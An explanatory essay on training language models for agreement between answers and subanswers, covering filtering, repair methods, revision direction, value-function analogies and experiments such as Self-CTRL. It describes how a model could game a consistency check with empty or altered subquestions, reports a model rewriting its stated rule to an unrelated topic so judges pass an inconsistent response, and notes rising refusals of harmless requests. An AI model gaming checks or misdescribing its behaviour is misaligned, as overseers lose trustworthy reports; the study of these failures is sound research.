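Selection uses the check as a filter. The developer has the model answer many questions and their subquestions, discards every set that fails, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues used this method on pairs in which a model gives an answer and then judges it. Their consistency fine-tuning maximises

log p(answer | question) + log p(verdict | question about the answer),

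averaged over the pairs that agree. The procedure uses no correct labels, so outside knowledge enters through the design of the questions and the definition of agreement.

As Li and colleagues repeat the process, the model produces more consistent pairs and the filter keeps more of them. In each round, they start again from the original model and fine-tune it on the new collection. Across six tasks, the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open language model, rose from 65.1 per cent to 85.9 per cent after one round and 94.1 per cent after three. Training on the unfiltered pairs resulted in 63.4 per cent consistency, so the improvement came from the filtering.

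The filter can also make some wrong answers more common in the training data. Suppose a model working through a collection of sums gets everything right 50 per cent of the time, drops a carry in the total 30 per cent of the time, and misreads a number in both the total and a subanswer 20 per cent of the time. The check removes the sets of answers with dropped carries. Correct sets then rise from 50 to 71 per cent of the data, but sets with misread numbers also rise, from 20 to 29 per cent.

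Filtering also distorts the mix of easy and hard questions. If a model passes the check on 80 per cent of easy questions and 30 per cent of hard ones, a set with equal numbers of each becomes 73 per cent easy after filtering. The developer can correct this by sampling more answers to the hard questions, as long as the model sometimes passes on them.

### Repairing answers before training

A developer can look for the most plausible way to make an inconsistent set of answers consistent, instead of discarding the set. An early example is ConCoRD, which Mitchell, Noh and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022). ConCoRD changes the answers a model returns without changing the model's weights.

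ConCoRD collects a few candidate answers to each question, along with the probability the model gives each one. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the candidates. A solver then picks one answer per question to maximise a product of factors. Each chosen candidate with probability p contributes p/(1 − p), and each violated relation contributes 1 minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

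In one of the paper's examples, a model ranks Tbilisi as the most likely capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 50 per cent and Kabul 40 per cent for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 80 per cent for Georgia. The second model gives a 90 per cent probability that Tbilisi can't be both. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores 0.67 × 4, or about 2.7, so the solver changes the Afghanistan answer, which had the lower probability.

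A setting called β controls how much weight the solver gives to the model's own confidence. At β = 1 the solver returns the original answers, and at β = 0 it uses only consistency. The developer tunes β on a small set of questions with known answers. This tuning and the second model's training in recognising implications and contradictions are the two sources of outside knowledge.

On yes-or-no questions about animals and other entities, ConCoRD raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 83.5 to 92.0 per cent for the smaller of two models. When one belief implies many others, a few implied statements to which the model assigns a low probability can outweigh the rest and make the solver reject the belief. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues added a bonus for keeping both a belief and what it implies. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) applies a similar solver to a tree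 of explanations that a language model generates for and against an answer.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that repairs inconsistencies between statements. Given a seed statement, the model writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each is true. The method then chooses the most probable set of truth values consistent with all the implications and contradictions, and fine-tunes the model on the statements marked true.

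A model might give the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a 60 per cent chance of being true, but give two statements that follow from it only 20 and 30 per cent. If the seed is true, both statements must be true as well. Marking all three true has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036, compared with 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 for marking all three false. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model rated it more likely true than false.

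A developer can instead declare the seed true, for instance because it comes from a trusted source. The repair must then mark both implied statements as true, and the model trains on all three. Akyürek and colleagues use false statements, such as the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, to test whether they can edit what a model believes. The same mechanism would spread a mistake in a trusted source to everything the model derives from it.

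### Who chooses the subquestions?

In amplification, H chooses the subquestions, although Christiano and colleagues expected that a very capable X might eventually take over that job too. A developer can also train a separate model to choose them. In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), a large model, the solver, first attempts a problem. A smaller model, the decomposer, reads this attempt and writes subquestions. The solver answers them and then tries the original problem again.

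The decomposer's reward has five parts. The decomposer gets a higher reward when its subquestions mention more of the people, objects and quantities in the problem, and when each subanswer addresses its subquestion. It also gets a higher reward when the solver performs operations in the right order, when the reasoning moves closer to a worked solution, and when the final answer is correct. Because these last three parts need worked solutions, the decomposer can't get the full reward just by writing questions that are easy to answer consistently.

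In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), a single model decides how many subquestions to ask about an image, answers them and gives a final answer. Its reward requires a correct final answer and the right format. If the final answer had to agree with the subanswers instead of being correct, the model would have an incentive to choose subquestions that make disagreement unlikely.

The simplest way for a model to game the check would be to repeat the original question as a subquestion, so that the check compares the answer with itself. The model could also generate subquestions whose answers fit any answer to the original question. To support a claim that a French sentence sounds angry, it could check whether the sentence is in French and whether it contains a verb. Less obviously, it could change the problem. A model that wrongly answers 60 to 17 + 25 + 8 + 30 could use 20 + 10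 and 10 + 20 as subquestions. Both subanswers would be correct and would add up to 60, so checking them wouldn't expose the error. Somebody also has to verify that the subquestions are a valid split of the original question.

A developer can discourage empty subquestions by rewarding the model's pass rate minus the rate at which a random answer would pass. Suppose there are 100 possible totals, from 0 to 99. If the model's total agrees with its subanswers to 17 + 25 and 8 + 30 in 70 per cent of cases, the reward is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. If the model asks only whether the total is even, and the answers agree in 85 per cent of cases, the reward is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. A subquestion whose answer is consistent with every total earns 1 − 1 = 0. But repeating the original question could earn 0.99, so the developer would still have to require subquestions simpler than the original.

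*Ask-E* (2026) trains a model only to write questions, and bases the reward on the distribution of answers from solvers no stronger than the model itself. A reward like this could penalize a subquestion to which every solver gives the same trivial answer, but it wouldn't show that a subquestion helps answer the original question.

### Costs and limits of the four uses

| Use | Main cost | Where checked answers enter | What it can change |
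|---|---|---|---|
| Computed target | Subquestions and subanswers for each new target | At the leaves | The top-level answer in each example |
| Penalty | Related questions in every training batch | In the ordinary loss | Any answer in the group |
| Reward | Many samples for each question | Only if someone checks subanswers | Whichever answers receive the reward |
| Selection or repair | Discarded samples, or a search for a consistent set | In trusted statements, if there are any | Any answer in the sets used for training |

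Producing a computed target takes fairly little compute per training step because the developer can reuse the target. Christiano and colleagues called X and H′ between three and ten times to produce each target, then trained on it about ten times. Computing a reward requires new samples as the model changes. Scoring eight top-level answers against one shared pair of subanswers takes ten samples per question, or 24 if each answer has its own pair.

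The number of sets a developer must generate for selection depends on the pass rate. If 60 per cent of sets pass, the developer generates about 1.7 sets for each one kept. If 5 per cent pass, the developer generates 20. Repair can use sets that selection would discard, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidate answers. For ten questions with two candidate answers each, ConCoRD compares every candidate with the 18 candidates for other questions, for a total of 360 comparisons. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this growth by relating each generated statement only to its seed.

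All of the procedures can run without checked leaves. Amplification would still produce targets if X answered the leaf questions badly, but it would train X to combine bad subanswers. Trusted leaves matter most when the developer uses agreement without any labels.

Rewards and selection can also reinforce only answers that the model already produces. If it never answers 80, there is no sample of 80 to reward or keep. A computed target doesn't have this limit, since applying the combination rule to 42 and 38 gives 80 even if the model has never given that total.

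## Should training revise the answer or the subanswers?

When an answer and its subanswers disagree, training can make them agree by changing either. In his exchange with Uesato, Christiano said consistency checks seem worse than amplification in that training on a check might tweak the subanswers to fit the answer, whereas amplification would change only the answer. He added that it wasn't clear whether this was a key distinction.

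### Dividing up a disagreement

Suppose the model answers 90 to 17 + 25 + 8 + 30, while its subanswers are 42 and 38. A developer can measure the disagreement by its square:

D = (A − A₁ − A₂)² = (90 − 42 − 38)² = 100.

Gradient descent lowers D by moving each number against its derivative, which is 20 for A and −20 for each subanswer. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers the answer by 2 and raises each subanswer by 2, giving 88, 44 and 40. The gap is now 4, so the next step moves each number by 0.8. Because all three move by the same amount, each covers a third of the original gap of 10. They settle at 86.67, 45.33 and 41.33, which pass the check but are all wrong, although two of the three were right before training.

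To revise the answer but not the subanswers, the developer treats the subanswers as constants when computing the gradient. Training then changes only the answer, A, which falls to 80. Amplification also revises only the answer.

Equal two-way revision does worse as the number of subquestions grows. With k subanswers, revising the answer closes only 1/(k + 1) of the gap. If a sum has nine correct parts and its total is too high by 10, training lowers the total by 1 and raises each part by 1.

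This changes if the developer also trains the model on the known answers 42 and 38. The combined loss is then zero only when the subanswers are 42 and 38 and the answer is 80, so two-way revision reaches the same result as one-way revision, even if the subanswers drift during training. If the developer can confirm only the 42, the answer and the other subanswer split the gap, settling at 85 and 43. Christiano's doubt about the distinction is therefore reasonable when all the leaves of the tree are trusted, but the direction of revision matters much more for subanswers that nobody checks.

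However, a language model produces all its answers from the same weights, so a training step that lowers the top-level answer may also change the subanswers. One-way revision removes the incentive to change the subanswers but doesn't guarantee that they stay the same.

### Value functions and the A-split example

Reinforcement learning has a long history with the same choice. Many systems learn a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

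value of a state = expected next reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a discount factor, often slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The current state's value corresponds to the answer, and the next state's value to a subanswer. Semi-gradient methods revise only the current state's value. Residual-gradient methods revise both.

Semi-gradient and residual-gradient learning can give very different values, as a textbook example known as A-split shows. Every episode begins in state A. Half the time the agent moves to B and then finishes with a reward of 1. The other half, it moves to C and finishes with a reward of 0. There is no discount, so the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Semi-gradient learning finds these values, but the simplest residual-gradient method, called naive, gives 1/2 for A, 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C.

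The naive method minimises the average squared difference between each state's value and the next state's value, or the reward on the last step. Suppose A has value 1/2 and B has value b. Then b appears in two squared errors, (b − 1/2)² for the step from A to B and (1 − b)² for the step from B to the reward. Their sum is smallest at b = 3/4. The same calculation for C gives 1/4. With these values, every step is off by 1/4, so the average squared error is 1/16. The true values do worse by this measure, with an average of 1/8, because they are off by 1/2 on the first step and exact on the last.

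The true values do satisfy the Bellman equation, because the average of 1 and 0 is 1/2. The trouble comes from squaring the error in each sampled episode before taking the average. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ),

where δ is the sampled error. At A, the true values make E[δ] zero, but δ is 1/2 or −1/2 and has a variance of 1/4. The naive method reduces this variance by pulling B and C towards each other. Semi-gradient learning can't do that, because the step out of A changes only A.

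A developer who samples subquestions could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a school has two classes of equal size, and everyone in one class passed an exam while nobody in the other did. The overall pass rate is 50 per cent. If the developer compares the model's overall pass rate with its pass rate for a randomly chosen class, the gap is 50 points every time, although all three answers are correct. A two-way squared penalty, given the same weight as training on the exam records, would move the class figures from 100 and 0 per cent to 75 and 25 per cent.

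The developer can avoid this by comparing the overall figure with the average of both classes. If there are too many classes to average, they can draw two classes independently and multiply the two errors instead of squaring one, since the expected product is (E[δ])². An agent in the real world usually can't retake a step, but a developer can easily ask a model another subquestion.

Better sampling doesn't solve every case. In a variation called A-presplit, half the episodes start in A₁, which always leads to B, and half start in A₂, which always leads to C. The learner can't distinguish A₁ from A₂, so it has to give them the same value. Drawing the next state twice from A₁ gives B both times, so the variance stays in the loss and the residual-gradient method still gives B and C values of 3/4 and 1/4. Semi-gradient learning again gives them 1 and 0. A language model that can't tell two hard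 questions apart could have the same problem, because a two-way penalty would change correct subanswers to make them more consistent with an answer that fits neither question exactly.

### Low disagreement and poor values

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared the two approaches on larger problems. They distinguished the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, from the value error, the distance from the true value. A developer can calculate the Bellman error from the learner's estimates but usually can't measure the value error.

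Errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If e is the error in the current value and e′ the error in the next one, the Bellman error in a deterministic environment is e − γe′. With γ = 0.99, a function that overestimates every value by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. A function whose values are each off by 1 in a random direction has an average Bellman error of 1, although its values are just as far from the truth. A function that overestimates every value by 100 also has a Bellman error of 1. With this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

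Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose that all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and that the data include a step from one state to another but nothing after it. With a discount factor of 0.99, values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation for that step, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. The second state is like an unchecked subanswer, which training can change to anything consistent with the answer.

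Fujimoto and colleagues then trained value functions to predict an expert controller's rewards on five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, changed the values on both sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the next state's value fixed while it trained the current one, and periodically updated the fixed copy. Some of the training data came from the expert and some from noisier versions of it, so the data did not fully cover what the expert would do. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot, with value error as a share of the average true value.

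| Noise level | Two-way: squared Bellman error | Two-way: value error | One-way: squared Bellman error | One-way: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At a noise level of 0.5, two-way revision almost eliminated the disagreement, but its values were off by 63 per cent. One-way revision left thousands of times more disagreement but was far more accurate, with lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots. The simulations were deterministic, so the sampling problem in A-split can't explain the difference.

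The two methods were much closer when the data came from the expert itself. Among value functions trained by the same method, those with lower Bellman error also had lower value error. So the two-way objective is usable when the data cover everything that matters, which in a tree of questions would mean training on the subquestions as well as the question.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that the one-way method's loss tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did, so the experiment doesn't show that one-way disagreement is a better measure of accuracy. They attribute the method's advantage to the training process, in which each round fits the values to a fixed target. If the target is accurate enough compared with the current values, the round improves them.

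### When one-way revision diverges

Even if training doesn't revise the target directly, the target can still change because it depends on the same weights as the answer. Suppose a question and its only subquestion both have the correct answer 0, and the combination rule requires their answers to be equal. The model has a single weight, w, and gives w as its answer and 2w as its subanswer. If w is 10, the answer is 10 and the target is 20. One-way revision with a step size of 0.1 raises w to 11, which raises the target to 22. Each step multiplies w by 1.1, so the answer and subanswer both grow without limit.

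Two-way revision doesn't have this problem. The disagreement is w − 2w = −w, so gradient descent on its square brings w to 0. The example is artificial, but Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, had already shown that one-way updates can diverge when states share weights. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that semi-gradient methods have had great practical success, but that most can diverge with nonlinear models or data from a different policy. Residual-gradient methods follow the true gradient of a loss, so they converge under mild conditions, though perhaps only to a local minimum.

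Baird also proposed mixing the two updates. In the example with a single weight, one-way revision pushes w up in proportion to w, and two-way revision pushes it down by the same amount. Any mixture that is more than half two-way revision therefore converges. But the mixture also brings back some of the pressure to change the subanswers.

Another remedy is to train on the subquestion as well. If we know that its answer is 0, gradient descent on ½(2w)² changes w by −4w times the step size, while one-way revision of the answer changes it by +w times the step size. Together they reduce w by 3w times the step size, so it goes from 10 to 7, then 4.9, and so on towards 0. Divergence in this example comes from revising the answer without training the subanswer it is revised towards.

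In a finite tree where the answers don't share weights, one-way revision can't diverge, because the answers settle one level at a time from the leaves up. Uesato's optimism about amplification is based on a similar recursion, in which the supervisor assesses each answer assuming its inputs are accurate, then assesses those inputs the same way. A shared model weakens the guarantee against divergence, because training one level can change the answers at a level that had already settled.

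### When the subanswers are wrong

One-way revision does harm if the answer was right. Suppose the model gives the correct total, 80, but misreads the 8 as 18 when it works out 8 + 30. Its subanswers are 42 and 48, so one-way revision changes the total to 90. Equal two-way revision gives a total of 83.33 and subanswers of 38.67 and 44.67. All three are wrong, but the total is off by 3.33 instead of 10.

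Revising the answer to match the subanswers could easily make it less accurate when a model has seen the combined fact more often than its parts. A model may know a country's population from thousands of documents but have only a vague idea of each district's population. Adding up the districts would replace a well-supported answer with a sum of guesses, even though each subquestion is narrower than the original question.

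How often does the answer have to be the culprit for one-way revision to pay? Suppose that exactly one of the three numbers is wrong, by 10, and that it is the top-level answer with probability p. After one-way revision, the answer has a squared error of 0 if it was the culprit and 100 if it wasn't. After equal two-way revision, the squared error is 44.4 or 11.1. One-way revision has the lower expected error if

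100(1 − p) < 44.4p + 11.1(1 − p),

which is true when p is greater than 2/3. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be wrong, one-way revision leaves the answer with an expected squared error of 67, compared with 22 for equal two-way revision and 33 for no revision at all.

Equal two-way revision is more cautious than one-way revision, which changes only the answer. It moves the three numbers to the nearest set that adds up. Since the correct set also adds up, this can't increase their total squared error. In both examples, it cuts that error from 100 to 66.7. One-way revision cuts it to 0 in the example where the answer was wrong, but doubles it to 200 in the example where a subanswer was wrong.

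### Revision in proportion to uncertainty

A developer who knows roughly how reliable each number is can do better than either rule. Let v, v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the errors in the answer and the two subanswers, and suppose that the errors are independent and average zero. Let x, x₁ and x₂ be the changes to make. A large change to a reliable number should cost more than the same change to an unreliable one, so the developer minimises

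x²/v + x₁²/v₁ + x₂²/v₂,

subject to the revised numbers adding up. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives the most probable set of correct values. Setting the derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier gives

x/v = −x₁/v₁ = −x₂/v₂.

Each number therefore moves in proportion to its variance. If g = A − A₁ − A₂ is the gap, the answer falls by g × v/(v + v₁ + v₂), and each subanswer rises by g times its share of the total variance.

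Suppose the answer is 90, the subanswers are 42 and 38, and their variances are 100, 1 and 1. The answer exceeds the sum of the subanswers by 10, so it falls by 10 × 100/102, or about 9.8, and each subanswer rises by about 0.1. The revised numbers are 80.2, 42.1 and 38.1. Both simpler rules are special cases of this one. Revision is equal and two-way when the variances are equal, and one-way when the subanswers have no variance. A checked leaf has no uncertainty left, so training should not revise it.

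The formula also works for the misread receipt if the developer knows which number is unreliable. If 48 has a variance of 100 because the 8 was blurred, while 80 and 42 have variances of 1, the revised numbers are 80.1, 41.9 and 38.2. But if the developer wrongly assigns the variance of 100 to the total instead, the total rises to 89.8, almost as far as under one-way revision.

A developer could estimate the variances by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers differ. That works for careless mistakes but not for consistent ones, such as a carry that the model drops every time, because the estimated variance would be near zero even though the answer is wrong. The developer could get a better estimate from questions with known answers, as long as the model is about as reliable on them as on the questions that nobody can check.

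### Forecast reconciliation

Forecasters have studied a version of this problem extensively. A retailer might forecast the sales of each shop and, separately, the sales of the whole chain. The shop forecasts rarely add up to the chain forecast, and forecast reconciliation adjusts the forecasts until they do.

The bottom-up method keeps the shop forecasts and replaces the total with their sum, so it revises only the answer. It suits a chain whose shops are easy to predict individually. The top-down method keeps the total and divides it among the shops, usually according to their past shares. If the chain forecast is 90 and its two shops normally sell in the ratio 42 to 38, their new forecasts are 47.25 and 42.75. This method suits shops whose sales vary widely from week to week while the total stays steady.

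The minimum-trace method uses all the forecasts. The variances of the forecast errors lie on the diagonal of a covariance matrix, and the trace is the sum of that diagonal. Among linear adjustments that make the forecasts add up and keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, the method picks the one with the smallest trace. For a single total, each forecast Aᵢ with error eᵢ becomes

Aᵢ − g × Cov(eᵢ, g)/Var(g),

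where g is again the gap. With independent errors, this is the rule that turned 90, 42 and 38 into 80.2, 42.1 and 38.1.

The covariances matter because an error shared by the answer and a subanswer cancels in the gap, so even the best possible revision can barely reduce it. Suppose the answer and the second subanswer each have a variance of 100, but their errors have a covariance of 99 because the model usually misreads the same number in both places. The first subanswer has a variance of 1 and an independent error. The variance of the gap is then 100 + 1 + 100 − 2 × 99 = 3. The best revision moves each number by a third of the gap, which reduces the variance of the answer from 100 to 99.7. In the earlier example with independent errors, it fell from 100 to about 2.

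A retailer learns its actual sales at the end of each week and can estimate the covariances from its past forecast errors. A supervisor of a language model has no such record for questions they cannot check, so they have less reason to trust a precise weighting. They may still know enough to make a rough choice, such as holding dictionary definitions fixed while revising claims about tone.

### Revising the reasoning to fit a known answer

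Sometimes the developer knows only the top-level answer. That answer is then certain, so any revision must be to the steps below it. Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman took this approach in 2022 with STaR, an early method for training language models on their own reasoning.

In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem before answering, and the developer keeps the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. For the problems it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes new reasoning that leads to it, a step called rationalisation. The model then trains on both kinds of reasoning, without the hints, and the process repeats.

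Rationalisation lets a model learn from problems that it can't yet solve. But the answer constrains the steps much less than the steps constrain the answer. If a model with subanswers of 42 and 48 learns that the total is 80, it could change 48 to 38 or 42 to 32. There are 81 pairs of non-negative whole numbers that add up to 80, and a filter that checks only the total accepts them all. Holding correct subanswers fixed leaves only one possible total. This is a reason to prefer revising the answer, regardless of which level has more errors.

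### Changing a rule or the behaviour it describes

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models in both directions and compared the results. Their method compares a model's description of its own behaviour with what the model does, rather than an answer with its subanswers. For instance, a model might state that it refuses requests that promote discrimination, then comply with one.

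The model produces the description and the behaviour separately, without seeing one while writing the other. A consistency function φ scores how well they match, and reinforcement learning raises the score. Explanation training changes only the description, and behaviour training changes only the behaviour. The developer can also combine the two losses:

L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation).

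To train one side, the system samples several candidates from it and compares each with a single reference output from the other side. Because the two sides share weights, training one can also change the other, so when λ is 0 or 1, an extra term limits how far the other side can drift.

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for all of them, but saw the stated probability for only 50. Pres and colleagues then applied explanation training to 40 of the other coins, using the model's own flips as evidence. A stated probability p received the score

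(h log p + t log(1 − p))/(h + t)

for a sequence with h heads and t tails. If the model had produced 70 heads and 30 tails, this score would be highest at p = 0.7.

They measured the result with R², which is 1 if every stated probability is exactly right and 0 if the stated probabilities are no more accurate than giving the average probability for every coin. Against the true probabilities of the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On ten coins kept out of this training, it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins. On the 40 training coins, though, direct supervision reached 1.00.

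Revising the description worked because the model's flips were already good. The model had learned them from sequences with the true probabilities, so making the description match the flips also brought it closer to the truth. If the flips had been wrong, the same training would have taught the model to give a description that matched its flips but not the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, the descriptions were rules about which requests the model refuses, and the behaviour was its responses to 756 safety-related requests. Eight copies of the language model, each prompted with a different ethical outlook, judged whether a response followed a rule, since there was no formula for deciding this. φ was their average score.

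The table compares the original model with models trained in each of the three ways. For the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the trained model would refuse a request, with and without seeing that model's rule. A gain of 0.81 means the rule removed 81 per cent of the errors Gemini made without it, and a negative figure means the rule made the predictions worse. For the second measure, Gemini used the rule to write requests that the model should refuse, and Pres and colleagues counted how many the model refused.

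| Training | Gain from seeing the rule | Refusals as the rule predicted | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 1% |
| Explanation (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | 3% |
| Mixed (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 7% |
| Behaviour (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 10% |

Behaviour training improved safety the most. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 15 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Mixed training reduced it to 3.5 per cent, and explanation training reduced it by less. After behaviour training, however, the model also refused more harmless requests.

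One example shows how the direction of revision can affect the model's answers and the rules it writes. A user asks the model to look through university applications for signs that minority candidates might not fit in. The original model offers to help despite having a rule against promoting discrimination, and all eight judges find the offer and the rule inconsistent. After behaviour training, the model refuses. After explanation training, it still offers to help, but its rule now forbids only things like suicide instructions and explosives recipes, and all eight judges find the offer and the rule consistent.

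In another example, the model agrees to write a policy that gives an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. Explanation training keeps that response but changes the rule for such requests to one about hacking credit card systems and describing methods of suicide. The judges had instructions to reject any rule about a different topic from the request, but all eight accepted this one. They were copies of a fairly small model, and Pres and colleagues expect larger judges to help.

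Narrowing the rule is a failure if the developer wanted the model to follow its principles, but it may be an improvement for an auditor, because the narrower rule describes more accurately what the model will do. With explanation training, the developer therefore has to read the new rules and decide whether the behaviour they describe is acceptable.

In a position paper a few months earlier, Pres and colleagues suggested that each direction would help the other, since better-aligned models should be easier to explain and models that explain themselves well should be easier to control. The experiment only partly supports this. Behaviour training did make the model more predictable, but mostly in a way that didn't depend on its rules. Gemini's accuracy at predicting the model without seeing any rule rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. The original rules were vague, and training the model to satisfy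 them made it generally cautious, which an outsider could have guessed. A comparison model trained only on judgements of its responses, with no stated rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the test with requests written from the rule. Agreement with a rule may therefore account for little of what behaviour training achieved.

The results also depend on the model complying with some requests and refusing others. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with most requests from the start. Its responses therefore gave little evidence of when it would refuse, and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

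When an answer conflicts with its subanswers, a developer needs evidence about which one is mistaken, because training the model can't change which one is correct. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42 whatever the model answers, so changing 42 to 45.33 can only make it wrong. Training can, however, change whether a rule correctly describes the model's behaviour. A false statement that the model refuses certain requests becomes true if the model is trained to refuse them. The developer can therefore choose between the rule and the behaviour according to which one they want to keep.

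## Does training for agreement with subanswers make models more accurate?

Training for agreement can make a model more accurate if conflicts between its answers and subanswers tend to expose wrong answers and the training corrects them. That depends on how often the top-level answer is wrong when the two conflict, and on whether the subanswers imply a better one. Experiments on images, law and medicine have mostly raised consistency by several percentage points and accuracy by much less. They also trained the models on correct answers, so even the small accuracy gains can't be attributed to consistency training alone.

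### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can correctly state both facts that a question requires and still get the question wrong. For example, it might correctly name a book's author and, when asked separately, that author's year of birth, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples with this pattern. Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The 2025 paper confirmed it in newer models and on more kinds of task, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

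In these cases the subanswers are correct and the top-level answer is wrong, so revising the answer to fit them would correct a mistake. But a subanswer can also be wrong when the top-level answer is correct. In an example from *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020), a model shown a photograph of yellow bananas correctly answers that they are ripe enough to eat, then answers that they are mostly green.

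To measure how often this happens, they paid people to write 238,000 simple questions about what a picture shows, each linked to a main question that takes some reasoning. They also tested whether the answers to the simple questions determine the answer to the main one. Without seeing the picture, workers answered 89 per cent of the main questions correctly when given the subquestions and their correct answers, compared with 52 per cent when given only the main question. The subanswers usually determine the main answer, but leave it open for about one question in ten.

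Selvaraju and colleagues then tested Pythia, a leading model in 2018 for answering questions about images. The table shows the results for pairs of a main question and one of its subquestions.

| | Subanswer right | Subanswer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer right | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Main answer wrong | 17.4% | 12.8% |

In 37 per cent of pairs, exactly one of the two answers was right, and slightly more than half the time it was the main answer. A developer who always trusted the subanswer in these pairs would therefore be right about half the time. The subanswers still gave some information about whether the main answer was right, since it was right 74 per cent of the time when the subanswer was right and 61 per cent of the time when the subanswer was wrong.

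Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, built a much larger test by using a program to split questions into subquestions. For example, the program splits the question of whether a phone is the first object a person touches after taking a picture into subquestions such as whether a phone is present and whether the person touches something. The resulting dataset, AGQA-Decomp, has 2.3 million question graphs, whose branches can share subquestions, with an average of 11.5 subquestions each. Hand-written rules determine which combinations of answers are contradictory.

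Gandhi and colleagues tested three video models, which often contradicted themselves and could reach high accuracy on a type of question while failing at the steps it should depend on. Across the graphs, each model's consistency had a weak negative correlation with its accuracy. The correlation was most negative for HME. They took this as a sign that HME was often wrong and carried its errors consistently between answers. A consistency check on such a model would pass many wrong answers.

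### Are the subanswers a better guide?

If a developer trains a model to match the answer its subanswers imply, the training target is only as accurate as that implied answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, gives some evidence of how accurate it might be. The researchers compared several ways of prompting a language model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model that came from the same base as Claude 1.3. They did no further training for the comparison and used correct answers only for grading and for a few worked examples in the prompts.

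One question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the simplest conditions, the model answers immediately, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or after seeing some (few-shot). With chain of thought, it reasons step by step before answering. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers subquestions in one continuous text: what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. With factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then uses the subanswers to choose a final answer.

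| Condition | Accuracy | Truncation sensitivity | Corruption sensitivity | Accuracy change in a biased context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.8% | – | – | −34.1 |
| Few-shot | 79.7% | – | – | −10.5 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

The last three columns measure faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. For the first, the researchers cut the reasoning short, and for the second, they inserted mistakes into it. The more the answer changed, the more it depended on the written reasoning. For the third, they added a feature that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

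Answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, and by between 3.4 and 5.3 points on each of the four sets of questions. It also protected the subanswers from bias the most. A biased context lowered accuracy by 16 points when the model wrote its subanswers in the same text as the original question, but by only 3.6 points when the subquestions were isolated. That is a reason to keep the subquestions separate in a consistency check, despite the lower accuracy.

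Training on factored answers might help a model that answers immediately. With worked examples, such a model was right 79.7 per cent of the time, while the factored answers were right 81.8 per cent of the time. A model that reasons first was already right 86 per cent of the time, so training it to give the factored answers on every question would mean training it on answers less accurate than its own. Compared with answering immediately, factored decomposition was six points more accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, but about two points less accurate on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

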